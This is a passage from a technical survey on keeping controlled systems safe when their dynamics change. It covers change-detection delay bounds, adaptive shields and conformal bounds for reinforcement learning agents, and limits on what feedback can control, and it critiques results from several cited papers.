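The rising threshold makes detection slower later in the period. For a change around the hundredth reading, the bound is about 88 readings instead of 111. A designer could restart the test at the start of each trip, and δ_F would then be the chance of a false alarm per trip.

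### From a late alarm to a safety bound

In the reserve condition, ℓ takes the place of the detection bound T, so the margin has to cover ℓ − 1 steps plus the time to respond. The system can then leave the safe set only if a mismatch occurs and the alarm comes later than ℓ, or if some other assumption fails. This gives

P(leaving the safe set) ≤ p·δ_D + ε,

where p is the chance of a mismatch during the trip and ε is the chance that another assumption fails, for instance because a disturbance exceeds its bound or the mismatch is one that nobody planned for. If a mismatch occurs once in 1,000 trips and δ_D is 1 per cent, late alarms contribute at most one unsafe trip in 100,000. If p is unknown, the designer can set it to 1.

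The Chernoff bound uses only readings taken after the change, so it holds regardless of the earlier readings or the cause of the mismatch, even if a hard manoeuvre broke the motor. False alarms do not appear in the safety bound as long as the backup controller keeps the system safe, but they determine how often that controller interrupts normal operation.

A larger margin makes a late alarm less likely, but the lost-input plant can reserve a margin for at most seven steps. Suppose that a test for this plant has q = 0.5 and the response takes no extra time. A margin for three steps leaves an operating range of 0.47 and a 12.5 per cent chance of a late alarm. A margin for five steps leaves a range of 0.25 and a 3 per cent chance. At seven steps the chance is 0.8 per cent. Reducing the chance to one in a million with this test would take 20 steps. Achieving that within seven steps would require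 a test with q below 0.14, which detects the fault at any given reading with a probability of at least 86 per cent.

### Weighting the delay by the growth

A test designed for the shortest average delay treats the tenth step of delay as no worse than the first. Halme and Koivunen describe a version by Poor that instead minimises the worst-case average of

(g^d − 1)/(g − 1),

where d is the delay and g is a constant that the designer chooses. With g = 1.2, multiplying this by the disturbance bound of 0.05 gives exactly the term that disturbances contribute to the state of the lost-input plant after d steps. Poor's test is CUSUM with log g added to the total at every step. For g = 1.2, the total rises by an extra 0.18 per reading whatever the data show.

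For a one-standard-deviation shift, the Chernoff bound on the probability of a long delay falls by a factor of 0.88 per reading under ordinary CUSUM with a fixed threshold. Because 0.88 is more than 5/6, the bound does not rule out an infinite expected excursion. With the term added in Poor's version, the factor is 0.79 and the expected excursion is finite. By the same calculation, the bound on the expected excursion is finite only for shifts above about 1.2 standard deviations with ordinary CUSUM, and above about 0.6 with Poor's version. The added term also makes the total fall more slowly on healthy readings, so Poor's version needs a higher threshold for the same γ. For shifts below about 0.6 standard deviations, its total rises on average even when nothing is wrong.

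*Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same tendency in continuous time, where an exponential penalty on delay leads to earlier alarms than a linear one. Halme and Koivunen also mention a test by Tartakovsky and colleagues for changes that are visible only for a limited period. The test maximises the probability of detecting the change within that period, which is close to what a detection deadline requires.

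### Changes that arrive gradually

Many faults, such as a worn bearing or a slow leak, develop gradually. *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (2017) studies changes that pass through several temporary phases, each with its own distribution, before the readings settle into a final distribution. The paper analyses two variants of CUSUM that adapt to the phases' unknown durations, and proves that both have average delays close to the best possible when false alarms are rare and the phases are long. These results concern only the average delay, so they do not limit the chance of a late alarm.

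When a fault grows steadily instead of appearing as a jump, a slower fault takes longer to detect but is smaller when the alarm comes. Suppose the average of the motor readings rises by 0.1 standard deviations per reading, and the test is designed for the exact rate of drift. The expected evidence after n readings is roughly 0.01·n³/6, so it reaches log 10,000 after about 18 readings, when the shift is 1.8 standard deviations. If the drift is ten times slower, this takes about 82 readings, but the shift is then only 0.8 standard deviations.

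Whether the longer delay matters depends on when the fault becomes dangerous. If the actuator of the lost-input plant loses 1 per cent of its original strength per step, the nominal controller still cancels part of the growth. With a fraction p of the strength gone, the state follows x' = 1.2p·x + w and stays within 0.05/(1 − 1.2p), which is inside the safe set until 79 per cent of the strength has gone. The system therefore has at least 79 steps to detect the wear, compared with seven after a sudden loss. A designer who relies on those steps has to be sure that the actuator can't also fail suddenly.

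### When the new behaviour is unknown

CUSUM needs f₁, but designers rarely know exactly how a broken machine will behave. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, use a generalised likelihood ratio test instead. At each reading, the test finds the change time and new average that best fit the data. It assumes only that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The table compares their bounds on latency for a shift of one standard deviation, with T = 10,000 and both probabilities at 1 per cent.

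| What the designer knows | Latency bound (readings) |
|---|---|
| Healthy and changed distributions | 111 |
| Healthy distribution only | 141 |
| Neither, but the first 9,000 readings are healthy | 638 |

The last bound is much too high, according to Huang and Veeravalli's simulations. Even so, a monitor that has to learn what healthy readings look like needs at least about 600 of them in this example before the guarantee applies. The test also takes more computation, because it cannot update a single total. In the simulations, it checks only for changes within the last 700 readings.

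The test can be run without knowing the size of the shift, but the delay depends on it. Halving the shift quadruples the main part of each bound. The designer therefore has to choose the smallest shift the margin will cover and, as with the undetectable drifts, make sure the system tolerates anything smaller.

Monitoring many sensors makes detection harder. If a change may affect K sensors by unknown amounts, the classical limit rises from (log γ)/D to about (log γ + (K/2)·log log γ)/D. Halme and Koivunen note that the second term in the numerator can exceed the first. With 100 sensors and γ = 10,000, the numerator is about 120 instead of 9. Tests that assume the fault affects only a few sensors are faster when that assumption is right.

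The healthy model can be uncertain too. In *RoS-Guard*, Zhu, Huang and Yang (2026) design a CUSUM-type test for linear systems whose measurement equations the designer knows only within a range. The test ignores any part of a change that an ordinary change in the system's state could also have produced, because the two look the same in the sensor readings. To ensure an average of γ readings between false alarms, they set the threshold in proportion to γ instead of log γ. Their bound on the average delay is then αγ/ρ², where α limits the total squared size of a measurement and ρ is the smallest change per sensor that the test considers. Since α is normally larger than ρ², the guaranteed delay is longer than the average time between false alarms, which makes the guarantee weak for safety purposes. The actual delay may be far shorter, but a designer can't rely on that when setting the reserve.

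### When the controller's actions hide the change

Many of these results assume that the readings are independent and that their distributions don't depend on what the controller does. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and the chosen action. A model mismatch changes these probabilities, and some actions make the change much easier to detect. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2016) shows that the expected delay is again about log γ divided by the information per step, but that this information depends on the controller's policy.

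One example is a shop that orders stock each period, where demand suddenly changes from a Poisson distribution with mean 2 to a uniform distribution. The shop's records show the exact demand unless it sells out, in which case they show only that demand was at least as large as the stock. Keeping more stock therefore gives more information about demand. When the shop can hold 20 items, the most informative ordering policy yields 8.45 units of information per step, while the policy that was best for the old demand yields 2.56, so detection takes about 3.3 times as long under the old policy.

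The most informative policy is costly if demand has not changed, so Banerjee and colleagues set two thresholds for the evidence of a change. Below the lower threshold, the shop follows the best policy for the old demand. Between the thresholds, it follows the most informative policy, and above the upper one it follows the best policy for the new demand. The table gives average costs over 1,000 simulations for two shelf sizes and two penalties for each lost sale.

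| Shelf size | Penalty per lost sale | Change time known | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 4,057 | 4,980 | 4,579 |
| 20 | 300 | 4,277 | 5,884 | 5,238 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,336 | 2,619 | 2,515 |
| 10 | 300 | 2,550 | 2,920 | 2,813 |

The second threshold removes 29 to 43 per cent of the extra cost of not knowing when the change happens. The gain is smaller with the smaller shelf, where the ordinary policy is already almost as informative as the best one. Banerjee and colleagues chose the thresholds to minimise cost, so the thresholds do not limit the probability of a late alarm.

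In a physical system, an informative action uses up part of the margin. Suppose the disturbance in the lost-input plant is roughly Gaussian within its bound, with a standard deviation of 0.025. The controller can add a small probing command that alternates in sign, which a dead actuator will not deliver.

- A probe of 0.04 shifts the readings by 1.6 standard deviations, so detection takes about seven steps on average. The healthy state now ranges up to 0.09, and the limit on the delay remains seven steps.
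- A probe of 0.08 shifts them by 3.2 standard deviations, so detection takes about two steps on average. The healthy state ranges up to 0.13, and the limit falls to six steps.

The larger probe lowers the limit by one step but shortens the average delay by about five. The probe's sign has to alternate because a constant probe can cancel the feedback command, which would hide a dead actuator.

*Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) considers a learning agent that cannot calculate the evidence directly because it does not have the transition probabilities. The agent instead applies a form of CUSUM to the rewards, with a setting for how large a change in the average reward to tolerate. It therefore cannot detect a mismatch that has not yet affected the rewards, even if that mismatch has already made the next manoeuvre dangerous.

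The probability of a late alarm is harder to bound when readings depend on earlier ones. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves such a bound for a chain that jumps at random between two states and has no controller.

*Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change* (2024) lets the alarm threshold depend on the current state, to minimize the performance lost relative to a controller that observes the change immediately. Xu and colleagues also vary their threshold with the state, but to keep recovery possible. For a safety margin, a state-dependent threshold would have to keep the probability of a late alarm below δ_D from every state in the operating range.

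## Reinforcement learning agents that tighten their limits as the dynamics shift

An agent that keeps learning can adapt to a model mismatch, but it has to act while it adapts, and its first actions still suit the old system. Some recent methods try to keep the system safe during this period by making the agent more cautious when the dynamics shift. They either reduce the risk the agent may take or assume a larger prediction error.

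Safe reinforcement learning usually gives the agent a cost as well as a reward, such as a cost of 1 whenever a car comes too close to another. The agent maximises its reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit, which still permits individual violations. A shield checks each action just before the agent takes it, letting safe actions through and replacing unsafe ones, as the ModelPlex controller monitor does for learning agents. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes shields from safety filters, like those built on control barrier functions, and from runtime assurance, which is SOTER's approach. A shield needs to predict what each action will do, and that prediction may be wrong after the dynamics shift.

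### Adjustment speed as a constraint

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes to treat future states as unsafe if the agent could not adapt quickly enough to handle them. The method describes the current dynamics by a short list of numbers called the context. A neural network computes the context from a sliding window of recent transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. A second network forecasts the context Δ = 10 updates ahead. With κ̂ for the estimated or forecast context, the size of the forecast shift is

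A_t = ‖κ̂_{t+Δ} − κ̂_t‖.

The method compares this with a recovery capacity C, which comes from training runs. For each past shift, it computes the share of the next 1,000 steps in which the agent violated its limits. If that share is at most a tolerated level η, the agent counts as having recovered. C is a chosen quantile of the sizes of the shifts from which the agent recovered. The ratio

ρ_t = A_t / (C + ε)

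then compares the adaptation needed with the adaptation available, and the tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If the ratio exceeds one, the risk threshold τ falls below its normal value τ₀:

τ_t = τ₀ − λ·max(0, ρ_t − 1).

If C is 2 and the forecast shift is 3, the ratio is 1.5. With τ₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.3, so the shield blocks an action with an estimated risk of 0.4, which it would normally allow.

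At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds the latest transition to the window and estimates the context.
2. It forecasts the context and computes A, ρ and τ.
3. It carries out the policy's action if the estimated risk is at most τ.
4. Otherwise it takes the lowest-risk action among those that pass, or a conservative fallback action if none does.

The lowest-risk action that passes is also the lowest-risk action overall, so the threshold affects how early the shield steps in but not which passing action it chooses. The algorithm can also use the ratio in learning by subtracting β·max(0, ρ_t − 1) times the estimated risk from the reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

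The method holds this reserve only while it forecasts a large shift, so it restricts the agent less than a permanent margin would. However, the agent may fail to recover even when the ratio is below one. Suppose it recovered from shifts of size 1, 2 and 4 but not from one of size 3. If C is the largest shift from which it recovered, C equals 4, and the method adds no reserve for a forecast shift of 3. An agent that counts as having recovered may also have violated its limits. With η at 5 per cent, it could do so in the first 50 steps after a shift.

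The theory has the same gap, because neither of Tomashevskiy's two results bounds the number of violations before the agent has recovered. The first is that, if the dynamics and the cost change smoothly with the context, the chance of a violation is at most α + Lδ, where α is the chance before the shift, δ is the size of the shift and L is the sensitivity to it. The second is that replacing a blocked action does not raise the predicted risk of the next step if the risk estimates rank the actions correctly.

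### Merging onto a highway

In the experiment, a car has to merge into traffic in the driving simulator highway-env. The traffic regime sets the density, speed and aggressiveness of the other cars and the noise in the observations. At each step the regime stays the same with probability 0.5 and otherwise switches. The agent is a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action. Each version of the agent trained for 20,000 steps with ten random seeds.

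The table gives the percentage of steps with a violation, with 95% confidence intervals. A violation is a collision or a dangerously close approach.

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9 ± 0.7 | 8.4 ± 0.4 | 7.0 ± 0.5 |
| Reward adjustment only | 5.6 ± 2.2 | 4.2 ± 2.7 | 6.0 ± 0.5 |
| Shield only | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 3.4 ± 1.7 | 3.1 ± 0.6 |
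| Both | 4.4 ± 1.0 | 5.4 ± 1.0 | 4.0 ± 0.3 |

The full method has the lowest rate only in the first column, where its interval overlaps with that of the shield alone. The shield alone does better than the full method in the other two columns, and so does the reward adjustment alone in the worst 1,000 steps. Tomashevskiy suggests that the two mechanisms interfere with each other.

The middle column of the table is doubtful. By the published definitions, the violation rate over the worst 1,000 steps of a run cannot be lower than the average rate over 1,000-step windows of the same run. Yet for the two single-mechanism versions, the table lists worst-window rates of 4.2 and 3.4 against averages of 5.6 and 5.1. Some of these figures therefore can't follow the definitions, and the ranking in that column may be wrong.

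The first column is also a poor measure of violations just after a switch. A regime lasts two steps on average, so each 1,000-step window contains about 500 further switches, and the column is close to an average over the whole run. Accordingly, the version without a safety mechanism has almost the same rate in the first and last columns. A plot of violations against the time since the latest switch is a more direct measure, but it is noisy, and the full method has lower rates over only parts of it. The paper does not fully report how well the agents drove, so some of the gain may come from a car that hardly merges.

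*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) had tested a similar ratio on the same task earlier in the year, together with two other ways of tightening. One of these turns a budget of violations into a threshold for each step. With a budget of 10 left for 100 steps, the threshold is 0.1, and a high ratio or heavy traffic lowers it further. Agents averaged 165 violations without constraints, 4.8 with fixed constraints and 1.6 with adaptive ones. The adaptive agents earned 8 per cent less reward than those with fixed constraints. But the detector reads the traffic regime directly from the simulator, so the test leaves out most of the delay in recognising a new regime, which could be the dangerous part on a real road.

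### A shift that nothing announces

The ratio can prepare the agent for changes that build up or follow a familiar pattern, but not for an abrupt shift such as a patch of ice. Just before such a shift, the recent contexts and the forecast are both steady, so the threshold stays at τ₀.

Just after the shift, the window still holds mostly old transitions. If it holds 20 and the network weights them equally, the context has moved only a quarter of the way to its new value after five steps. The risk estimates use this context, so they mostly describe the old dynamics. Once the window contains only new transitions, the forecast may again predict no further change. The ratio then drops back towards zero, even if the policy has not yet adapted.

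The capacity C may also be out of date. It reflects how well the agent recovered during training, and research that Tomashevskiy cites has found that neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn over time. According to the earlier paper, its safety conditions may fail under abrupt changes outside the forecaster's experience.

### Shielding when friction and mass are unknown

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, consider robots whose friction, mass, damping, inertia and gravity change from one run to the next without the agent being told. Their method estimates the effect of these hidden parameters while the robot moves. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions that neural networks learned beforehand:

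predicted next state = b₁·g₁(s, a) + … + b_k·g_k(s, a).

The functions g stay fixed, and a least-squares fit to recent transitions gives the weights b. Fitting a few weights is fast and needs no retraining. The policy also receives the weights, so it can act differently on a slippery floor.

The shield uses conformal prediction, a method that ranks past errors, to set a bound Γ on the prediction error. With n past errors and an allowed failure probability δ, Γ is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest error. For 100 errors and δ = 2 per cent, that is the second-largest. If all orderings of the past errors and the next one are equally likely, the next error stays within Γ with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

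For each candidate action, the shield then computes

safety score = ν(predicted next state) − 2·L·Γ,

where ν measures the distance to a violation and L limits how fast ν can change. The factor of 2 allows for one error in the robot's own position and one in the positions of the obstacles. The shield picks at random among the best-scoring actions with a positive score. If no action has one, it takes the action with the highest score.

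Suppose L is 1, Γ is 0.03 metres and an action would leave the robot 0.07 metres beyond its required distance from an obstacle. The score is 0.01, so the action passes. If the floor has just become slippery and the robot slides 0.12 metres further than predicted, it ends up 0.05 metres inside the forbidden zone.

When the robot is farther from danger than it could travel in one step, the shield lets the policy act without using the learned model. Kwon and colleagues set this distance to 0.275. It works as a reserve as long as no change in the dynamics lets the robot move farther than that in a step, but it covers only one step. Covering seven steps would require a distance of about 1.9.

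### The theorem and its first hundred steps

Theorem 1 limits the long-run share of steps with a violation to

δ + ε̄·(1 − δ),

where ε̄ is the average probability that no action passes the check. When an action passes, a violation requires an error larger than Γ, which has a probability of at most δ. When none passes, the proof assumes a violation. With δ = 2 per cent and ε̄ = 5 per cent, the limit is 6.9 per cent.

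The proof makes these assumptions:

- The prediction error stays within Γ with a probability of at least 1 − δ at every step.
- The hidden parameters do not change during a run.
- The safety measure ν changes smoothly with the state.
- The shield samples enough actions to find a passing one if any exists.

The first assumption matters most. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that errors along a run depend on each other, which standard conformal prediction does not allow. They therefore use an adaptive version and collect errors afresh in each run, so that errors from the old dynamics cannot distort the bound. This leaves the shield without a conformal bound for the first 100 steps of each run, when the dynamics are new. The theorem concerns an infinitely long run, so violations in all of these steps would not affect its limit.

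A shift in the middle of a run would leave the bound out of date. Suppose the record holds 500 errors from the old dynamics, and every error after the shift is larger. With δ = 2 per cent, Γ stays at the level of the old errors until the record contains ten new ones, or twenty if it holds 1,000 old errors.

The adaptive version reacts faster. As Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, explain, it replaces the fixed failure probability with a working value α_k that changes at every step:

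α_{k+1} = α_k + γ·(α − miss_k).

Here α is the target rate, γ is the step size, and miss_k is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers α_k, which raises the bound. With 500 old errors, α = 2 per cent and γ = 0.005, the bound reaches the size of the new errors after three misses instead of ten. Three steps would be short enough for the lost-input plant only if the state was within 0.47 of zero when the input failed, and the update rule does not keep the state in that range.

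Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks each, drawing the hidden parameters from ranges outside those used in training. The shield, combined with a training objective that discourages unsafe actions, generally gave a good balance of reward and violations, even though the competing methods received the true parameters. The sensitivity results were more mixed. The table gives the percentage of steps with a violation late in training, averaged over three seeds, for RCPO, a standard method, and for the combined method with 5, 10, 20 or 50 sampled actions.

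| Robot and task | RCPO | Combined method, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Point, reach a goal | 2.50 | 1.96 to 2.34 |
| Point, press a button | 1.69 | 1.58 to 2.43 |
| Point, push an object | 0.63 | 0.51 to 0.90 |
| Point, circle | 2.47 | 1.38 to 2.16 |
| Car, reach a goal | 2.23 | 1.84 to 2.65 |
| Car, press a button | 1.89 | 1.52 to 1.99 |
| Car, push an object | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.86 |
| Car, circle | 1.58 | 1.28 to 1.88 |

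Only two of the eight tasks improved at every sample size, and more samples did not reliably help. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the sampling and to large prediction errors, which can make the safety scores misleading. Every entry in the table exceeds the cost limit of zero used in training.

### A margin that grows with surprise

Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, tie the margin directly to how badly the model predicted. Their controller cannot measure the full state, so it works with a latent state, a compact internal estimate. A learned model gives a probability distribution for the next measurement o_{t+1}, and the surprise is

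S_t = −log p(o_{t+1} | latent state, command).

A large surprise changes the model and tightens every limit by a margin c·S_t, where the designer chooses c. The controller then plans its commands within the tightened limits.

The controller can compute this surprise only after the measurement arrives, so its first command after an abrupt shift uses a margin set when the predictions were good and the surprise was small. Suppose the lost-input plant is following a moving target and its input fails at x = 0.8. One step later, before the margin has grown, the state can be 1.01, which is outside the safe set.

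The safety lemma does not fill this gap. It requires the margin to be at least the model's uncertainty about the next state multiplied by the sensitivity of the limit. After an abrupt shift, that uncertainty still describes the old dynamics. The paper says that safety needs only a bounded prediction error, but the lemma takes the bound from the model's own distribution.

The surprise formula can also loosen the limits, because p is a density for a continuous measurement and can exceed 1, which makes the surprise negative when the model is precise. With the noise levels in Nuchkrua and Boonto's simulation, a perfectly fitted model would have an average surprise of about −4.8. The proofs assume that the surprise is never negative, so the designer would have to add a constant to it.

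It is also unclear how surprise affects the speed of learning. According to the text, a large surprise makes the model adapt faster, but the theorem that limits the model's drift caps the step size at η/(1 + S_t), so a surprise of 9 cuts the largest allowed step to a tenth of η. This cap keeps the model stable but can lengthen the period in which its predictions are wrong.

In the simulation, the dynamics switch abruptly at step 300. The surprise jumps, the model adapts, tracking recovers, and the states and commands stay within their limits throughout. The test is mild, because the task moves one state variable between −1 and 1 while the limits are at ±3. The system is also stable before and after the switch, so its state would shrink towards zero without any control. A comparison controller with a fixed margin also stayed within the limits, but it tracked the target less well.

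### Average rates and the interval after a shift

An agent can have a low average violation rate and still fail after every shift. Suppose the dynamics shift once every 10,000 steps, and the agent then violates its limits for ten steps. Its violation rate is 0.1 per cent, far below a 2 per cent limit, but if one violation means a crash, the machine crashes after the first shift.

To cover the delay, a guarantee has to limit the chance of any violation between the shift and the moment when the method has adjusted. A limit δ on the chance of a violation at each step gives a weak guarantee of this kind, because the chance of any violation over d steps is then at most d·δ, or 14 per cent for seven steps at 2 per cent each. The limit has to hold at each step of the delay, so a limit that holds only on average isn't enough. The bound on late alarms for statistical tests covers those steps, because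 it holds whenever the change happens.

*When World Models Lie* shows how long an average takes to become informative. *When World Models Lie* (2026) bounds the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the allowance. The bound holds with high probability for runs like those used in calibration. Besides the target rate α and a calibration tolerance, it contains the term

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT),

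where T is the number of steps and λ the step size of the adaptation. With α and λ both at 5 per cent, this is 20/T. After 1,000 steps it adds 2 percentage points, and after 100 steps it adds 20. During the first 21 steps the bound is above 100 per cent, so it would permit an excessive error at every one of them. The method does hold its allowance at the maximum at the start of a run, when it has little data. This protects the start, but a shift later in the run may come after the allowance has shrunk.

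*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) gives a similar guarantee that the long-run share of errors is at most α. The filter becomes more cautious after early violations, and early tasks calibrate it for later ones. That may be acceptable for a robot that bumps into soft obstacles in a laboratory, but it doesn't help a machine that its first violation would destroy.

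Wu and colleagues warn that repeated severe violations can make the state diverge faster than the standard rule adapts. They therefore multiply each miss by 1 + β·c, where c measures the severity of the violation and β sets how strongly the rule reacts to it. With β = 10 and a severity of 0.5, one violation counts as six misses. The bound can jump to its maximum after a single step, but the severity is zero until the state has left the safe set. The guarantees limit the long-run frequency and cost of violations, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they permit occasional ones.

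*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) gives a probability bound that does apply to the first step. It concerns adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. The paper assumes that the distribution of prediction errors changes by at most ε in total variation, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than ε. The next error then stays within its bound with a probability of at least 1 − α − ε, which is 85 per cent for α = 5 per cent and ε = 10 per cent.

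The paper states that this bound is not guaranteed to hold for each particular state or for several steps together. If the same ε held at every step, the chance of at least one excessive error in three steps could be as high as 45 per cent. After a complete brake failure, ε could be close to 1, which would make the bound uninformative. The filter's safety condition also requires a gap of at least 3 metres, which is 2.5 metres more than the collision threshold. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, this physical reserve lasts half a second.

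Other 2026 papers bound quantities related to detection time. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests whether a learned safety certificate still fits the observed motion. Its bounds limit false alarms at every step, and a setting allows more false alarms in exchange for earlier detection, but the bounds do not limit how late a true alarm may be. *CIPS* (2026) calculates the longest allowable time between a monitor's checks. This extends the reasoning behind SOTER's period Δ, but a monitor may need many checks to detect a shift.

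*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not cover abrupt changes beyond the assumed disturbance bounds. It also calls for designers to check detection errors, response delays and the feasibility of recovery together whenever they change the policy, the monitor or the backup controller. For an adaptive shield, one such check would be to replace Γ with the largest error that any planned-for shift could cause, even while the predictions are still good. The shield would then be ready for the first step after the shift, but it would block many actions that are safe under the current dynamics.

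## When the state grows faster than any controller can learn the dynamics

A reserve gives the controller time to find out what has changed, but that time is useful only if the controller has a safe action to take in the meantime. In some systems, every input is dangerous under at least one model that still fits the data. In others, the state moves into new regions faster than the controller can learn the dynamics there from its measurements.

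### An input that may push the wrong way

The plant x' = 1.5x + bu has the safe set |x| ≤ 1. The coefficient b is either 1 or −1, but its sign is unknown to the controller, perhaps because someone may have wired a motor backwards.

The next state is 1.5x + u under one sign and 1.5x − u under the other. The larger of the two in magnitude is 1.5|x| + |u|. If |x| is above 2/3, this exceeds the safe limit of 1 even when u is zero, so every input is unsafe under at least one sign. Testing can't help, because the controller can learn the sign only after the input has acted.

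If the state is below 2/3, the controller can safely learn the sign by applying a small input. At x = 0.6, for example, u = 0.1 takes the state to 1.0 or 0.8, depending on the sign. The controller can tell from the reading which sign is correct, and its next input can bring the state to zero. With a disturbance of up to 0.05, the trial input has to be larger than 0.05 for the reading to be conclusive, so the controller must start from below 0.6.

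A change in the sign of b during operation is more dangerous. While b is 1, the command u = −1.5x cancels the growth exactly. After the sign flips, the same command doubles the growth, and the state triples at every step. Operation must therefore stay within 1/3 if the controller detects the flip after one step, and within 1/9 if detection takes two steps.

With a disturbance of 0.05, normal operation needs a range of 0.05. From there, a flip can take the state to 0.2, 0.65 and then 2.0 over the next three steps. The longest tolerable delay is two steps, compared with seven for the lost-input plant. If the delay is random, the expected excursion becomes infinite once the average delay reaches 1.5 steps.

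The controller can gain time by setting its input to zero at the alarm. Suppose the alarm comes at the first reading beyond 0.05, when the state is at most 0.2. If the controller keeps using the old command law, only one more step is safe. With no input, the state reaches at most 0.35, 0.58 and 0.91 in the next three steps, so the system has three steps to identify the sign and switch.

The same difficulty can arise with any set of candidate models. For each model i, let U_i(x) be the set of inputs that keep the system recoverable if model i is correct. If no input belongs to all of these sets, the controller has to guess which model is correct, however good its detector is. This is why Fulton and Platzer's learning agent and Yang and Ozay's algorithm both require a common safe action.

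A common safe input for the next step may not be enough to keep the system safe until an alarm. The unknown-sign plant has such inputs when the state is below 2/3, but each of them moves the state further from zero under one of the signs. Zero is therefore the only state where the controller could wait indefinitely for an alarm.

### How much uncertainty feedback can handle

If there are only two candidate models, one good reading is enough to tell which is right. If the dynamics could be almost any function, each reading gives the function's value at only one state, and the controller has to estimate its value everywhere else.

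Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied this problem for a plant with one state variable,

y' = f(y) + u + w.

The function f is unknown, and the disturbance w is bounded, but the controller doesn't know the bound. The controller may use any rule that depends on past readings. Xie and Guo measure the uncertainty about f by

L = lim_{α→∞} sup_{x,y} |f(x) − f(y)| / (|x − y| + α).

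Roughly, L is the steepest average slope of f over long distances. For any slope ℓ above L, there is a constant c such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ℓ|x − y| + c for all x and y. Finite jumps don't affect L because c absorbs them. A bounded function has L = 0, f(y) = 2y has L = 2, and f(y) = y² has L = ∞.

The threshold is L = 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. Below it, a single controller keeps the state bounded for every f in the class, every starting state and every bounded disturbance. At or above it, for every controller there is some f in the class that makes the state grow without limit.

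L measures only the part of the dynamics the designer doesn't know, so it can be much smaller than the plant's growth rate. If f(y) = 10y + g(y) and only g is unknown, the controller can cancel 10y, and the threshold applies to g alone.

### The controller below the threshold

Xie and Guo's controller learns from its nearest past experience:

1. It finds the past state closest to the current one.
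2. It takes the plant's response at that past state, which is the state that followed minus the input, as its estimate of f now.
3. It chooses an input that cancels this estimate and steers towards the midpoint of all states visited so far.

If the current state is very close to a past one, the estimate is good, so the controller steers to its actual target. Otherwise, Xie and Guo explain, stability comes first, and the controller steers to the midpoint to keep the next state near the past ones, where the estimates are more accurate.

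A proof by Li and Shi (2017), in *Feedback Capacity over Networks*, which extends the result to connected systems, shows where the number 2.91 comes from. Let R_n be the width of the range of visited states after it has grown n times. The newest state can be at most R_n − R_{n−1} from its nearest neighbour, so the estimate of f is wrong by at most L(R_n − R_{n−1}) plus a constant. The next state lands within that distance of the midpoint, and the range already extends R_n/2 on either side. Therefore

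R_{n+1} ≤ R_n/2 + L·(R_n − R_{n−1}) + constant.

Suppose the range keeps growing by a factor of 1 + s. Once it is wide, the constant no longer matters, and the inequality requires

L ≥ s + 3/2 + 1/(2s).

The right-hand side has its minimum, 3/2 + √2, at s = 1/√2. If L is below this minimum, no growth rate satisfies the inequality, so the range has to stop growing.

### The function that defeats every controller above it

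Above the threshold, an adversary can choose f so that the range grows at least as fast as this recursion. Suppose L is 3, the visited states run from 0 to 3, and the state has just jumped from 1 to 3. Between 1 and 3, f could rise or fall with slope 3, so f(3) could be 6 above or 6 below f(1), and the controller has to choose its input without knowing which.

The two possible next states are 12 apart. The controller's best option is to centre them on the midpoint of the explored range, 1.5, so the next state is either −4.5 or 7.5. Either way, the range widens from 3 to 7.5 and the state is again at the end of an unexplored stretch. The unknown-sign problem then repeats on longer and longer stretches, and the range grows to 17.25, 37.9 and 80.8.

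The slope of f on a stretch has no effect until the state arrives there, so the adversary can choose it at that moment without contradicting any earlier reading. Although the adversary seems to react to the controller, its choices add up to one fixed zigzag function that could have been the true f from the start. Li and Shi use a construction of this kind, with a steeper slope, for connected networks.

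A real machine is unlikely to have dynamics that zigzag exactly this way. A plant above the threshold may be easy to control in practice, but no controller can guarantee control of the whole class. Knowing more about the dynamics also raises the threshold, as Xie and Guo show for functions with a known symmetry, where the value at y determines the value at −y.

### A bounded state can still be unsafe

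Stabilisation here means only that the state stays bounded, which is much weaker than staying in a given safe set. The table shows the recursion with equality and without the constant, for a range whose width starts at 1 and first grows to 3.

| L | Widest range | Times the range grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 42 | 7 |
| 2.8 | about 4,900 | 16 |
| 3 | no limit | never stops |

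The first four rows all count as stabilised. With L at 2.5, however, a designer relying on this calculation would have to start from a range no wider than 1/42 of the safe set. The disturbance and the jumps in f would also have to be small on that scale. Li and Shi's bound on where the state eventually settles depends on both, and the designer doesn't know them in advance.

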